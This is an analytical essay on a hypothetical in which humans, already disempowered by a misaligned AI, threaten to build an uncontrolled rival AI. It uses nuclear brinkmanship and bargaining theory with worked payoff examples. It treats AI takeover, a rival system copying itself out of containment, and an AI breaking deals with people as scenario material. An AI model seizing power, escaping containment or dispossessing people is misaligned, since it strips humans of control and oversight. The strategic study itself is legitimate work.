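# Threatening to Build an Unaligned Rival AI: Credibility, Brinkmanship and Doomsday Devices

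## What the threat is and when it could arise

Threatening to build an unaligned rival AI is a hypothetical bargaining strategy for people who have already lost most of their power to a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. Suppose this AI, the incumbent, has become stronger than humanity, but some surviving people still know how to build powerful AI systems. They could threaten to build a rival AI that nobody would control and that might damage the incumbent, kill the people who built it, or both. The main difficulty is whether the incumbent would have reason to believe them. Cold War strategists such as the economist Thomas Schelling faced the same problem when they asked how a state could credibly threaten a nuclear war that would destroy that state.

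No single published work appears to set out this exact threat in full. Parts of it are discussed in nuclear strategy, bargaining theory, decision theory and writing on AI takeover, though mostly in relation to other cases. The closest formal treatment, Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), models what people can get from an AI that no longer needs them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers people who threaten to produce only enough for their own subsistence, so that a predatory AI has nothing to take. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to build advanced AI with nuclear brinkmanship, but its players are human rivals. Proposals for making deals with misaligned AIs, such as Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, mostly concern an earlier period, when developers still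 hold the power.

### The situation

In one scenario, the incumbent runs most of the world's power stations, factories, data centres and weapons. It has not killed everyone, perhaps because doing so would take more effort than it is worth. Millions of people live in regions it has not yet needed. Some are engineers who once trained large AI models, and they have a store of AI chips, a source of electricity and copies of older models to start from. They cannot defeat the incumbent, but it cannot be certain that it knows where every chip is. The two sides are bargaining over the terms on which both will survive.

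People might ask for land to live on and farm, a fixed share of the energy supply, and freedom to run their communities without interference. They would threaten, "Grant us these terms, or we will race to build another powerful AI that neither of us controls."

There are good reasons to assume that the rival would be uncontrolled. People in this position have already failed once to build a powerful AI that shares their goals, and they would now be trying again with less equipment and less time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that striving to reach advanced AI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices, which could end with humanity losing control altogether. They are writing about the United States and China, but survivors working in hiding would be under heavier pressure than either. The assumption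 also keeps this threat distinct from an attempt to build an AI that people could control. If people could build a powerful AI that served them, they would want to build it no matter what the incumbent conceded, so the incumbent would gain nothing by giving in.

Why should the incumbent care about one more AI? *Option control*, an essay on how to keep an AI from having the option to take over, examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent. If that is right, a rival is the one thing people could still make that might seriously hurt the incumbent. (Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has drawn a darker conclusion from people's ability to build a second superintelligence: that it gives the first one a reason to remove them.)

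### How much leverage the threat could give

Mohseni's model shows how much people could gain from such a threat if the incumbent AI believed it. In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI may depend on people for labour and infrastructure, or it may be fully independent of them. If bargaining fails, people can destroy a fraction γ (gamma) of the AI's potential output. If the AI is fully independent and cares nothing for people, conceding a share x leaves it with 1 − x of its potential output, and refusing leaves it with 1 − γ. It therefore prefers a deal only when x is smaller than γ, so people cannot extract a larger share of the resources than the share of its output they can destroy.

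In the formula Mohseni uses for computations, people are as well off as they were before AI when they hold 1/s of all resources, where s is the number of times more productive AI has made resources in human hands. If s is 10, they need a tenth, and γ must exceed 0.1. Mohseni does not discuss the rival AI, but the same threshold can be applied to it. If refusal would create a 50% chance that people complete a rival, and a completed rival would reduce the incumbent's output by 40%, the expected loss is 20%. An incumbent that simply weighs expected losses would give up a tenth of all resources to avoid that. People who only want to survive need just a few per cent, so they need much less leverage than people who want their old standard of living back.

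The same model indicates when the threat could arise. Mohseni assumes that γ shrinks as AI grows more capable, because a given amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output. Riots, sabotage and even nuclear weapons would therefore become weaker threats. A rival AI might remain a strong threat for longer, since the damage it could do would depend on its own abilities rather than those of the people who started it. But the incumbent has a head start, and its lead may be widening. The threat could arise only after people have lost the power to switch the incumbent off and before the incumbent can find every chip or withstand any newcomer.

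In the model, γ is a number that describes the loss when talks fail. The calculation leaves out whether people would choose to impose that loss, given what it would do to them. For a rival AI, that question is harder to answer than how large γ is.

### When a threat is believed

A credible threat is one that the target believes the threatener will carry out if the target refuses. A bank's threat to repossess a car is credible because the bank gets the car. Parents' threat to cancel a holiday they have paid for and badly want is much less credible, because their children can often tell that they don't want to cancel it. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that this problem arises because a threat burdens the threatener only if it fails. By then the threatener has already lost what it wanted and often has no further reason to carry out the threat.

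Strategists distinguish deterrence from compellence. Deterrence keeps someone from acting, as when a neighbour warns that he will call the police if there is loud music after midnight. Compellence makes someone act or stop something already under way, as when the music is playing and the neighbour says he will call unless it stops. Slantchev explains that a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep promising to comply soon. His example is Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, who told the Soviets he would wait for an answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this bad strategy because the Soviets could have used the wait to make their missiles operational.

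Survivors might use their threat for deterrence ("leave this valley alone") or compellence ("give back the power station"). Compellence looks harder here, because an incumbent that grows stronger every month gains from any delay. Deterrence is vulnerable to what Slantchev calls salami tactics, in which the opponent takes steps too small to trigger the threatened response. An incumbent could take one field, then one water source, then one transmission line, and it is hard to imagine people risking extinction over any one of these.

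Game theorists judge whether a threat is credible by reasoning backward. They start with the last decision, ask what the person making it would prefer at that point, and use the answer to predict the decision before it. Suppose an employee tells her manager that she will resign unless she gets a raise. The manager considers what she would do after a refusal. If she has another job offer, she will probably leave, so the manager should take her seriously. If she has no offer and has rent to pay, she will probably stay.

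Slantchev applies the method to a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States blockades the island, the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade, and if it does, the United States decides whether to fight. At the last step, in his account, the Americans would lose more by ignoring an open challenge than by fighting, so they would fight. The Soviets foresee this and turn back. The threat works because the Americans would want to carry it out if the Soviets ran the blockade.

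### Why the plain threat fails

In its plain form, the rival-AI threat is "concede or we build it". The tree below applies backward reasoning to it. The numbers are invented, and each side's score runs from 0 to 100 on its own scale.

```
The incumbent AI chooses
 |
 |-- concedes ...................... people 60, incumbent 95
 |
 |-- refuses, and people choose
      |
      |-- back down ................ people 20, incumbent 100
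      |
      |-- build the rival AI ....... people  3, incumbent 50
```

The 3 comes from supposing a 95% chance that building the rival kills everyone. In the remaining 5%, the two AIs hold each other in check and people end up as well off as under a concession, so the expected score is 0.05 × 60 = 3.

At the last move, after the incumbent has refused, people get 20 by backing down or 3 by building, so they back down. The incumbent can predict this. It therefore expects 100 from refusing and 95 from conceding, and it refuses.

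Making the rival far more destructive to the incumbent, even enough to lower the incumbent's payoff from 50 to zero, would not change the result, because play never reaches that branch. The result depends on how people would compare their own two options after a refusal. With these numbers, they would build only if the chance of extinction were below two thirds (at exactly two thirds, building is worth 20, the same as backing down), or if life after backing down were worth less than 3.

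The plain threat therefore fails even though the incumbent has a great deal to lose. Conceding would lose it 5 points, while the disaster would lose it 50, so it would concede if it thought there was more than a one in ten chance of people carrying out the threat. But the incumbent is certain that they will back down. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of the disaster instead of the disaster itself.

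### Would a misaligned AI negotiate at all?

The tree also assumes that the incumbent bargains, which some writers on AI risk doubt. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, defended bargaining in an April 2024 comment on Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He argued that war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade for rational parties who are well enough informed and able to talk. He thinks this holds whatever the parties value. Economists routinely model strangers, firms and countries as caring nothing for one another, and their models rarely predict war as the normal state. He thinks it also holds when one party is much more powerful than the other. His rough default is a world in which humans receive less than 1% of income and still live well.

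Dung replied in the same discussion that a single, unified agent with enough power and no concern for other people's welfare would plausibly try to take control of humanity. This objection applies here because the incumbent is assumed to be such an agent. Barnett instead envisions many competing AIs, and his optimism rests partly on them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, disputed the economic argument. He wrote that economists have not settled what causes wars among humans, and that many departures from the simplest model do predict war. In his example, the AI side puts its chance of winning at 99%, while people put theirs at 50%. If each side insists on roughly what it expects to win by fighting, people demand half of everything, the AI offers a hundredth, and no settlement satisfies both. Barnett granted that human irrationality could plausibly lead to such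 a war but denied that it would be the default, since people are already irrational and most of them do not live in war zones. Later in the thread, Dai raised a cause he thought more likely. Even if the AI side agreed to peace, people might have no way to know that it would not dispossess them once it was stronger still.

That last point can make the threat credible. If people expect to lose everything eventually once they back down, backing down is worth close to nothing, and building the rival becomes the better gamble. But if they also expect the incumbent to break any deal it makes, a concession is worth close to nothing too. They then have reason to build the rival whatever the incumbent says, and the incumbent has no reason to concede. For the plain threat to work, people must expect ruin if the incumbent refuses and they back down, yet trust its word if it agrees. Both beliefs can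 be true together, but an incumbent that led people to hold both would be unusual.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, is the fullest treatment of bargaining between people and AIs as a question about war. Goldstein accepts that most conflicts end short of war because fighting destroys what the parties are fighting over. But he argues that two of the standard causes of war, poor information about the other side's strength and promises that nobody can trust, are especially likely between people and AIs. He limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models don't apply to a system dramatically stronger than people, just as they don't apply to a person who steps on an ant-hill, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing in a conflict.

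Barnett's argument and Goldstein's limit both depend on how much the incumbent could lose from conflict. An incumbent that has already won has little to fear from the people it defeated, so the ordinary reasons for compromise are weak unless people can restore some of the danger. They could try to do so by threatening to build a rival. On Barnett's reasoning, a successful threat would lead the incumbent to negotiate, but Dai's objections about mistaken odds and broken promises would still apply to those negotiations.

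### How it differs from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A better-known proposal that also links AI to nuclear deterrence is easy to confuse with this one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage any rival state's bid for dominance through AI. The sabotage could range from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

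States in a MAIM standoff threaten to stop an AI project, whereas the survivors threaten to start one. This difference affects how credible the threats are. If a rival ignores a state's warning, the state may well prefer sabotaging the project to waiting, provided that the retaliation is bearable, because sabotage removes the danger it feared. Survivors who carried out their threat would be building an unaligned AI that they themselves fear.

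Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the sabotage MAIM relies on may not be feasible against some adversaries, and that a state which cannot sabotage a dangerous project may see few other ways to survive. In the survivors' case, this objection applies to the incumbent, which has a reason to wreck the survivors' AI project before it is completed. The survivors' threat lasts only as long as the incumbent cannot reach their hardware.

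## The case that a small risk can be threatened where certain ruin cannot

People who would never choose to build an uncontrolled rival might still choose to run a small risk of one appearing. In the tree above, a risk between one in ten and two in three would have changed the incumbent's choice while remaining acceptable to people. They could not set a risk in that range with the plain threat, which was to build the rival outright.

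Schelling explained how to use such a range in chapters 7 and 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His examples are nuclear crises, burglars and a hitchhiker with a gun. Applying his argument to survivors and an incumbent AI extends it beyond the cases he discussed.

### Scaling a threat down

Someone who makes a promise has to keep it if it works, so a father who offers his son a car for good grades, when a bicycle would have been enough, wastes the difference in price. But a threat has to be carried out only if it fails, so an oversized one looks harmless. In Schelling's example, someone threatens to blow up himself and his opponent when a threat of mild discomfort would have been enough. If the opponent complies, the exaggeration has done no harm.

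But threats of any size sometimes fail because the threatener has misread what the target wants, the message doesn't get through, or the target can no longer comply. Schelling therefore considers a fractional threat, in which the threatener commits to a set probability of carrying out the punishment.

In his model, a target that complies gets 0. A target that defies the threat gains 1 if nothing happens and loses X if the punishment comes, so it does better to comply once the probability of punishment is above 1/(1 + X). The threatener gains 1 from compliance, gets 0 from defiance that goes unpunished, and loses Y if the punishment comes, because it hurts both of them. Let P be the chance that the threat fails whatever its size, and let π be the probability of punishment after a failure. A threat large enough to move the target is then worth, on average,

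(1 − P) − P × π × Y

to the threatener. The probability π appears only on the cost side, so the threatener should choose the smallest value that still moves the target.

Suppose X is 9, Y is 19 and one threat in ten fails. Any probability of punishment above 10% will move the target. Threatening certain punishment is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 × 19 = −1, so the threatener would do better to say nothing. Threatening the same punishment with a probability just above 10% is worth about 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 19 = 0.71, so that threat is worth making.

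Survivors would have to allow for a high P, since they would be guessing at the preferences of an AI whose goals people had already failed to control. Schelling discusses a similar uncertainty about burglars. If every burglar steals either for money or for fun, a modest chance of arrest will deter the first kind and nothing will deter the second, so raising the chance further has no benefit. If burglars vary by degree, a higher chance of arrest deters more of them. People who were unsure of their incumbent's preferences might want to threaten somewhat more than the minimum risk, although this would also increase the danger to themselves.

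Attaching a probability to a threat also lets someone scale down a punishment that comes in only one size. In Schelling's model, a half chance of ten lashes is as strong a threat as a certainty of five. Someone who wants tear gas but has only a grenade can threaten a chance of using the grenade. Survivors would be in much the same position. They could not promise that an AI nobody controls would do only moderate damage, but they might be able to vary the odds that it was ever built.

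### Why "we might" is not enough

The fractional threat reduces the expected harm if the threat fails, but it does not by itself make the threat credible. In chapter 7, Schelling assumes that the threatener can commit to the lottery, and in chapter 8 he considers where the uncertainty could come from.

The risk cannot come from the threatener's own indecision. A person who says he may carry out a threat admits that the choice is still his, and the target will ask what he would choose. If survivors said, "Refuse, and we might build the rival," the incumbent would still predict that they would back down, and their backing down would confirm its prediction.

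When a threat leaves something to chance, the threatener does not fully control whether the disaster happens. Suppose two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. The other has no reason to believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, and the other may well start rowing. Schelling stresses that the rocking has to put the boat in real danger. Similarly, a government cannot frighten an enemy by announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure that they can keep the peace.

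Survivors who wanted to create a shared risk might start training a powerful AI in stages, on makeshift equipment that could not reliably contain it. Each stage would carry some chance that the system escaped and grew into a rival. This assumes for now that people could set that chance and stop the training when they chose. At each stage, they would have to decide only whether to accept a little more risk of their own extinction, rather than choose extinction outright.

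This changes the last move in the tree. Suppose the whole process carries an 11% risk of creating a rival that kills everyone, and the incumbent concedes if the process ends without disaster. People can then expect 0.89 × 60, or about 53, from going ahead and 20 from backing down, so they would go ahead. The incumbent can predict this too, so it concedes at once and loses 5. If it refused, it would expect to lose 5.5 (11% of 50) on top of the concession it would make later.

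Schelling applies the same idea to brinkmanship. He describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, with uneven footing, so that nobody can say exactly how likely a slip is. If two climbers are roped together, one who walks a few steps down the slope endangers both without any wish to fall. Brinkmanship, in this sense, means deliberately entering into this shared risk because the other side may find it intolerable. This differs from the usual picture of the brink as the edge of a cliff, where a climber can stand on firm ground and decide whether to jump. If he is roped to another climber, his threat to jump is no more believable than the threat to sink the boat.

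The element of chance can come from the ordinary unpredictability of groups. Schelling argues that even a calm and responsible government cannot fully predict its own decisions in a crisis. Its officials disagree about values and about the enemy's intentions, the outcome may depend on who happens to be in the room, and someone with delegated authority may act as the president would not have. Survivors scattered over several regions would probably be even less predictable. A council might vote to stop the training while one group of engineers carried on. The incumbent could be quite sure that most survivors wanted to live and still be unsure what they would collectively do. Schelling thinks it makes sense to keep an opponent guessing, as long as the opponent is not guessing about the threatener's motives.

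A threat of this kind can also remain credible after the enemy ignores it. If a state threatens certain war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the state must either fight or lose its reputation. If it threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can take that risk and will most likely avoid war and still be believed. The enemy learns little from the absence of war. Schelling compares this to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which is no evidence that the game is safe.

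Theorists still build on this reasoning. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a crisis between two states over something that neither would deliberately start a nuclear war to keep. They may still fight a conventional war over it, and that war carries a risk of becoming nuclear.

### A risk that continues until the target complies

The 11% example hides a difficulty. Once people have run the risk and survived, the incumbent has no reason to concede unless it expects further refusal to bring more danger.

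Schelling addresses this difficulty in his account of compellence. To deter an enemy's advance, he writes, an army may only need to burn the bridges behind it, since it then cannot retreat and the enemy must decide whether to attack. To force an enemy to retreat, the army has to do something like set fire to the grass behind it while the wind blows towards the enemy. The army must then move forward, and the enemy has to get out of the way. Compellent threats therefore often consist of a punishment that has already begun and stops when the target complies.

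A moderate risk can put continuing pressure on a target, but certain disaster cannot, because it would be over before the target could respond. Schelling suggests a 1% chance of enormous disaster for every week the enemy fails to comply, which he treats as roughly similar to inflicting 1% of the disaster each week. In his purest illustration, a roulette wheel inside a box determines each day whether a war starts. Survivors who wanted a power station back could continue the dangerous training until the incumbent withdrew from the station.

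In ordinary deterrence, a small probability is a convenient substitute for a large one, because nothing happens unless the target misbehaves. In compellence, Schelling argues, a small probability is superior and even necessary, because the risk begins as soon as the threat is made, and even a target that gives in immediately needs time to comply. Suppose the incumbent agrees at once but needs two weeks to hand over the power station and let people check that it has gone. At a risk of 1% a week, people face about a 2% chance of disaster even though their threat has succeeded, compared with 51% at a risk of 30% a week.

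Schelling's story about the hitchhiker shows why the risk must come in degrees. The hitchhiker pulls a gun on the driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Until the car speeds up, the hitchhiker has no reason to believe the threat. After that, both are in danger for as long as the hitchhiker takes to understand and obey. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver could not use speed as a threat, because the only speed that would frighten the hitchhiker would kill them both.

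Graduated risk also gives defenders a way to respond to the small encroachments that Slantchev calls salami tactics. Schelling reinterprets the American troops stationed in Europe as a series of trip wires, rather than the single trip wire for nuclear war that many strategists saw. Each wire is attached to a chance mechanism, and the daily probability of war rises as the enemy moves from one to the next. Survivors might copy this by increasing the scale of their AI training each time the incumbent took something. They could believably accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe for a week in response to losing a single field, even though no field would be worth a catastrophe.

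### How much risk each side will accept

How large a risk must be depends on what the target would lose by giving in. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first delivered in March 1959, Ellsberg (1968) describes a two-player game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the outcome or punish the victim. The threatener must make the punishment plausible enough for the victim to comply.

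The term for "plausible enough" in that analysis is critical risk. Looking back on it in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), Ellsberg explains that a target's critical risk is how sure it must be that the threatener will carry out the threat before it will consider yielding. The coercer has to raise the risk that the target perceives, or lower the target's critical risk, until the perceived risk is higher.

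The people making the threat also have a limit on the risk they will accept, since they would suffer the disaster too. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats the two sides alike. He defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail rather than give way. To calculate it, he divides the difference between the state's payoffs from winning and submitting by the difference between its payoffs from winning and disaster. Resolve in this sense is critical risk, applied to both sides.

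Applied to survivors and an incumbent AI, the calculation needs four quantities:

- C is how good life is for people if the incumbent concedes.
- R is how good it is if the incumbent refuses and people stand down. Disaster counts as 0.
- w is the fraction of its potential output that the incumbent loses by conceding.
- L is the fraction it loses if the rival emerges.

If people run a total risk p and then receive the concession, their expected payoff is (1 − p) × C, which they prefer to R as long as p is below 1 − R/C. The incumbent expects to lose p × L by holding out and w by conceding, so it prefers to concede once p is above w/L. A threatened risk can work only if it falls between these limits, which requires w/L to be smaller than 1 − R/C.

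Suppose the incumbent would lose 2% of its output by conceding and 50% if a rival were built. It will then concede to any risk above w/L, which is 0.02/0.5, or 4%. If people score a concession at 100 and standing down at 60, they will accept a risk of up to 40%, so any risk between 4% and 40% is acceptable to them and enough to make the incumbent concede. If they score standing down at 97, they will accept at most 3%, which is too small to make it concede.

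| Life after standing down (R, when C is 100) | Highest risk people accept | Risk above which the incumbent concedes | Risks that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 4% | 4% to 80% |
| 60 | 40% | 4% | 4% to 40% |
| 90 | 10% | 4% | 4% to 10% |
| 97 | 3% | 4% | none |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The threat is more believable when people have little left to lose than when they already find coexistence tolerable. More precisely, its credibility depends on how much better winning would be than standing down. People in a miserable position would have little reason to run any risk if they expected a concession to improve it only slightly.

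Powell similarly expects a small nuclear state to be able to deter the United States from trying to overthrow its regime, despite the enormous difference in strength. A government that fears losing power will run a large risk to prevent it, while a regional dispute is seldom vital to the United States. Survivors defending their last farmland would resemble that government. The comparison fails if the farmland also matters a great deal to the incumbent, because w would then be large.

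The incumbent can influence R. If it keeps taking land, people's lives get worse and they will accept more risk. It might therefore prefer to treat them well enough that they no longer want to gamble. With w/L at 4%, it would have to raise R above 96, and people would then have most of what they wanted without any formal concession. The prospect of a threat could thus restrain the incumbent before anyone made one, but only if the incumbent thought ahead about how desperate people might become.

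The size of the demand also matters. Ellsberg compares the Cuban missile crisis with the failed American attempt, from 1964, to force North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. He argues that the Soviet Union could remove its missiles from Cuba without sacrificing its regime or its society. He judges that many American officials were wrong to think the stakes were similarly modest for North Vietnam. North Vietnam's critical risk appeared much higher than the Soviet Union's, the risk it perceived was much lower, and the United States could do very little to change either.

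Survivors could make the same mistake by asking for too much. If they demanded 30% of the incumbent's output instead of 2%, w/L would rise from 4% to 60%. Even if the larger share raised C from 100 to 120, people with an R of 60 would accept a risk of only 50%, which is less than the 60% needed to make the incumbent concede. A modest demand is therefore easier to enforce. If L were smaller than w, no risk would be enough, because the incumbent would rather face the rival than concede.

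### If the concession is uncertain

The human limit of 1 − R/C rests on the assumption that if people run the risk and survive, they get the concession. In practice the incumbent might keep refusing, or agree and later break its word, as Wei Dai feared.

Suppose people think there is only an even chance that a concession will follow and last, and that otherwise they will end up with R. With C at 100 and R at 60, surviving the risk is worth 80 on average, so the highest risk they will accept falls from 40% to 1 − 60/80, or 25%. If the chance of a lasting concession is one in ten, surviving is worth 64 and the limit is about 6%, barely above the 4% needed to move the incumbent. If R is 90, the range between the two disappears much sooner, since even odds reduce the human limit to about 5%.

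People will accept a large risk only if they expect the incumbent to give in, and the incumbent will give in only if it expects them to accept a large risk. A change in either expectation can therefore weaken a strong threat, even if the rival would be just as dangerous as before.

### The contest of nerves

A small risk becomes large if it continues for long enough. A 1% weekly chance of disaster amounts to about 9.6% over ten weeks and 41% over a year. These totals are less than the sum of the weekly figures because the disaster can happen only once. The total passes the incumbent's 4% during the fifth week and reaches the 40% that people with an R of 60 would accept after about 51 weeks.

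If the incumbent expects people to continue for months, it should concede on the first day, because it will concede eventually and each week of delay adds risk. If it expects them to give up after three weeks, it should wait, because waiting carries a 3% chance of losing half its output, an expected loss of 1.5%, whereas it would lose 2% by conceding. Each side therefore has to judge how long the other will hold out.

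Schelling acknowledges that starting a risky process does not guarantee a win unless the threatener can make it irreversible, because the opponent may stand firm and hope that the threatener stops first. He still considers this an improvement, because the opponent no longer wins by default if nobody acts. Both sides are in danger until one gives way. Survivors would get the same improvement by creating a continuing risk of a rival AI instead of only threatening to build one.

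Powell compares such a contest to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. Each side decides how high it will let the risk go before it quits, and the side with the higher bid wins. Both sides, however, run the risk until the lower bidder quits. If people would hold out until the risk reached 20% and the incumbent until it reached 6%, the incumbent would quit at 6% and people would win, but only after running a 6% risk of extinction themselves.

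A side that knows the other will accept more risk has no reason to start a contest, because it would run a risk and lose anyway. Powell concludes that there is no crisis when both sides know which of them is more resolute. If the incumbent knew that its own limit was 4% and people's was 40%, it would concede before any dangerous training began. If both knew that people's limit was only 3%, people would never start. Crises arise when neither side is sure which is more resolute and each thinks the other will probably quit first.

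In that situation, the limits in the table are only upper bounds on the risk people would actually run. In Powell's example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state with a resolve of 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept 10% if that guaranteed victory, but running more risk only somewhat improves the chance that the other side gives up first. Powell describes his numbers as merely suggestive. If survivors behaved similarly, those with an R of 90 might stop well before the total risk reached 4%, and the incumbent would have little reason to give in to them.

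Each week that people and the incumbent both hold out, each side learns that the other is more determined than the most timid opponent would have been. The danger they have already survived should not affect what either does next, because the next week carries the same 1% chance as the last. But each side revises its estimate of how much longer the other will continue, and in Powell's account one side eventually decides that the other is so unlikely to back down that continuing is not worth the risk.

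In Powell's model, a side that seems tougher does better, because its opponent gives up sooner and it can press a little harder. Survivors would therefore want to look as though they had nothing left to lose, even if they were living fairly well. An incumbent that understood this would discount their claims of desperation and look at how they lived.

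## The case that nobody would believe it

In Schelling's example, a person rocking a rowing boat can capsize it even though they want to stay dry. Sceptics doubt that leaders who stay in control of a training programme can create a similar risk of unintended disaster. If people decide every step, somebody has to choose to take the fatal one, so the threat is no easier to believe than "concede or we build it".

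### Who takes the last step?

Powell raised this objection to nuclear brinkmanship in 1985. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022/23), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott answer him and quote his view that Schelling's threat relies on "a particular irrational act". However slowly a crisis builds, someone must eventually choose all-out war. If no rational leader would do that, the risk of war could come only from an accident or real irrationality.

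Suppose survivors plan ten training runs, each larger than the last. The first nine produce systems that people can contain, and the tenth produces a rival that nobody can contain. People would stop after the ninth run, because they prefer a poor life to almost certain extinction. The incumbent can work this out in advance, so none of the first nine runs worries it. In the earlier example, a training process with an 11% risk of disaster was enough to make the incumbent concede. That risk has to come from containment failing, because the chance that people would choose to go ahead with the tenth run should be close to zero.

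History offers less support for wars that nobody chose than strategists once assumed. In the introduction to a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), Jacques Hymans recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that much of the theory of inadvertent war rests on one case, the crisis of July 1914. Trachtenberg thought that even there the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not lose control of events, but gave up trying to keep the peace after weeks of strain and let things take their course. Hymans notes that other scholars dispute this reading. A survivors' council might similarly give up and stop supervising its engineers. That is easier to imagine than a vote for extinction, but it is still a decision, and the incumbent would have to judge how likely the council was to make it.

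### Is there a step that people could survive?

Powell distinguished two ways to coerce a nuclear-armed enemy. The risk model is Schelling's brinkmanship, in which escalation is partly beyond anyone's control. In the punishment model, leaders stay in control and make limited attacks. The enemy gives in because of the damage already done and the prospect of more. Powell argued that the punishment model replaced the risk model once neither side could disarm the other, because rational leaders would keep their attacks limited.

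Limited punishment is easier to threaten because the threatener can survive carrying it out. A state with a hundred warheads can destroy one military base and hold back the other ninety-nine. Survivors would need an AI that hurt the incumbent and then stopped, such as one that could disrupt the incumbent's power grid for a week but could not improve itself or spread. They would have to know beforehand that its abilities fell within a narrow range, strong enough to do damage but too weak to take over. If it were weaker, it would barely harm the incumbent, and if it were stronger, people could not recall it. Survivors could blow up a transmission line instead, which would be a limited punishment, but then they would be coercing the incumbent through sabotage and would not need the rival AI.

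States that threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects can take smaller steps, starting with covert interference. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state might have to consider firing missiles at a data centre to uphold deterrence, which would risk nuclear escalation. A limited attack like this also creates a risk that both states share.

Powell returned to the subject in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), where he added a trade-off between power and risk that leaders have faced in some real crises. The more force a state uses, the more danger it creates. Survivors would probably face a similar trade-off. An AI trained on more chips could do the incumbent more harm but would also be more likely to escape the survivors' control, so they could not count on building a very frightening rival at very little risk.

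The threat to build a rival AI therefore fits the risk model much better than the punishment model, and it needs a real source of chance.

### How leaders can keep the choice and still create a risk

Pauly and McDermott agree that a rational leader would never choose mutual annihilation. But they argue that the risk remains because leaders are not reliably rational and do not control everything that happens around them. They describe three sources of risk: accidents, imperfect self-control and imperfect control of other people.

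Accidents are the most familiar source of risk. Armed forces have shot down civilian airliners at tense moments, over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and over Iran in 2020. In Powell's formal model of brinkmanship, risk grows simply because a crisis continues, but Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders can also raise it deliberately by putting forces on alert, approving dangerous flying near enemy aircraft, or giving field commanders more authority over nuclear weapons.

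But an accident alone does not start a nuclear war. Even if a warhead went off by mistake, someone would have to decide to retaliate. Pauly and McDermott therefore replace Schelling's curved slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and can still decide whether to climb further down.

An AI accident could lead to disaster without any further human decision if a system copied itself out of the survivors' data centre and could keep growing. In this respect the threat may be more credible than a nuclear one. Powell's objection allows for accidents, and it loses much of its force if an AI could escape from a run that people meant to contain. But the incumbent could still choose to hunt down an escaped copy, and the more confident it was of catching one, the less it would have to fear from an accident.

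The second mechanism is imperfect self-control. Anger, pride or humiliation can lead people to make a choice they would reject when calm, and Pauly and McDermott particularly emphasize the desire for revenge. Diplomats sometimes invoke such emotions openly. In 1973, when the superpowers were threatening to intervene in the Yom Kippur War, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow had become so angry that they wanted to send troops.

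If the incumbent cut off a valley's water and thousands died, the survivors might feel the same way. In the original tree, people scored 20 by backing down and 3 by building the rival. If revenge were worth more than 17 points to them, they would build it. They might also release whatever they had trained so far because they wrongly believed a raid on their data centre had begun.

Emotion can also make people more careful. Pauly and McDermott cite research in which anger made people more willing to take risks and fear made them less willing. An incumbent that kept people afraid without angering them might face less danger than one that humiliated them.

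In the third mechanism, somebody other than the leader makes the choice. In September 1944 Arthur Harris, the head of Britain's bomber force, received clear orders to focus on German oil and transport. He kept bombing cities, and only 6% of his bomb tonnage the following month went to oil targets. The survivors' engineers might ignore their council in the same way, and the council could make this more likely by letting each laboratory decide when to begin a training run.

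Pauly and McDermott include limited war under this heading because a leader in full command of his own forces can cross a line that he didn't know the enemy had drawn. The enemy then decides whether to escalate. This version would be nearly useless to survivors. If they began a harmless training run and the incumbent mistook it for a finished rival, the incumbent would probably attack them. That risk falls almost entirely on people, so it gives them no leverage over the incumbent.

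Loss of control also undermines promises of safety. In 1757 the French general Montcalm besieged the British at Fort William Henry with the help of warriors from many Indigenous nations. He warned the defenders that once his cannon opened fire he might be unable to restrain his allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on his promise of safe passage. His allies had come for plunder, did not accept the terms and felt cheated. Some of them attacked the British column as it left, causing dozens of casualties. Montcalm could not keep his promise because, as he had warned, he did not fully control his allies.

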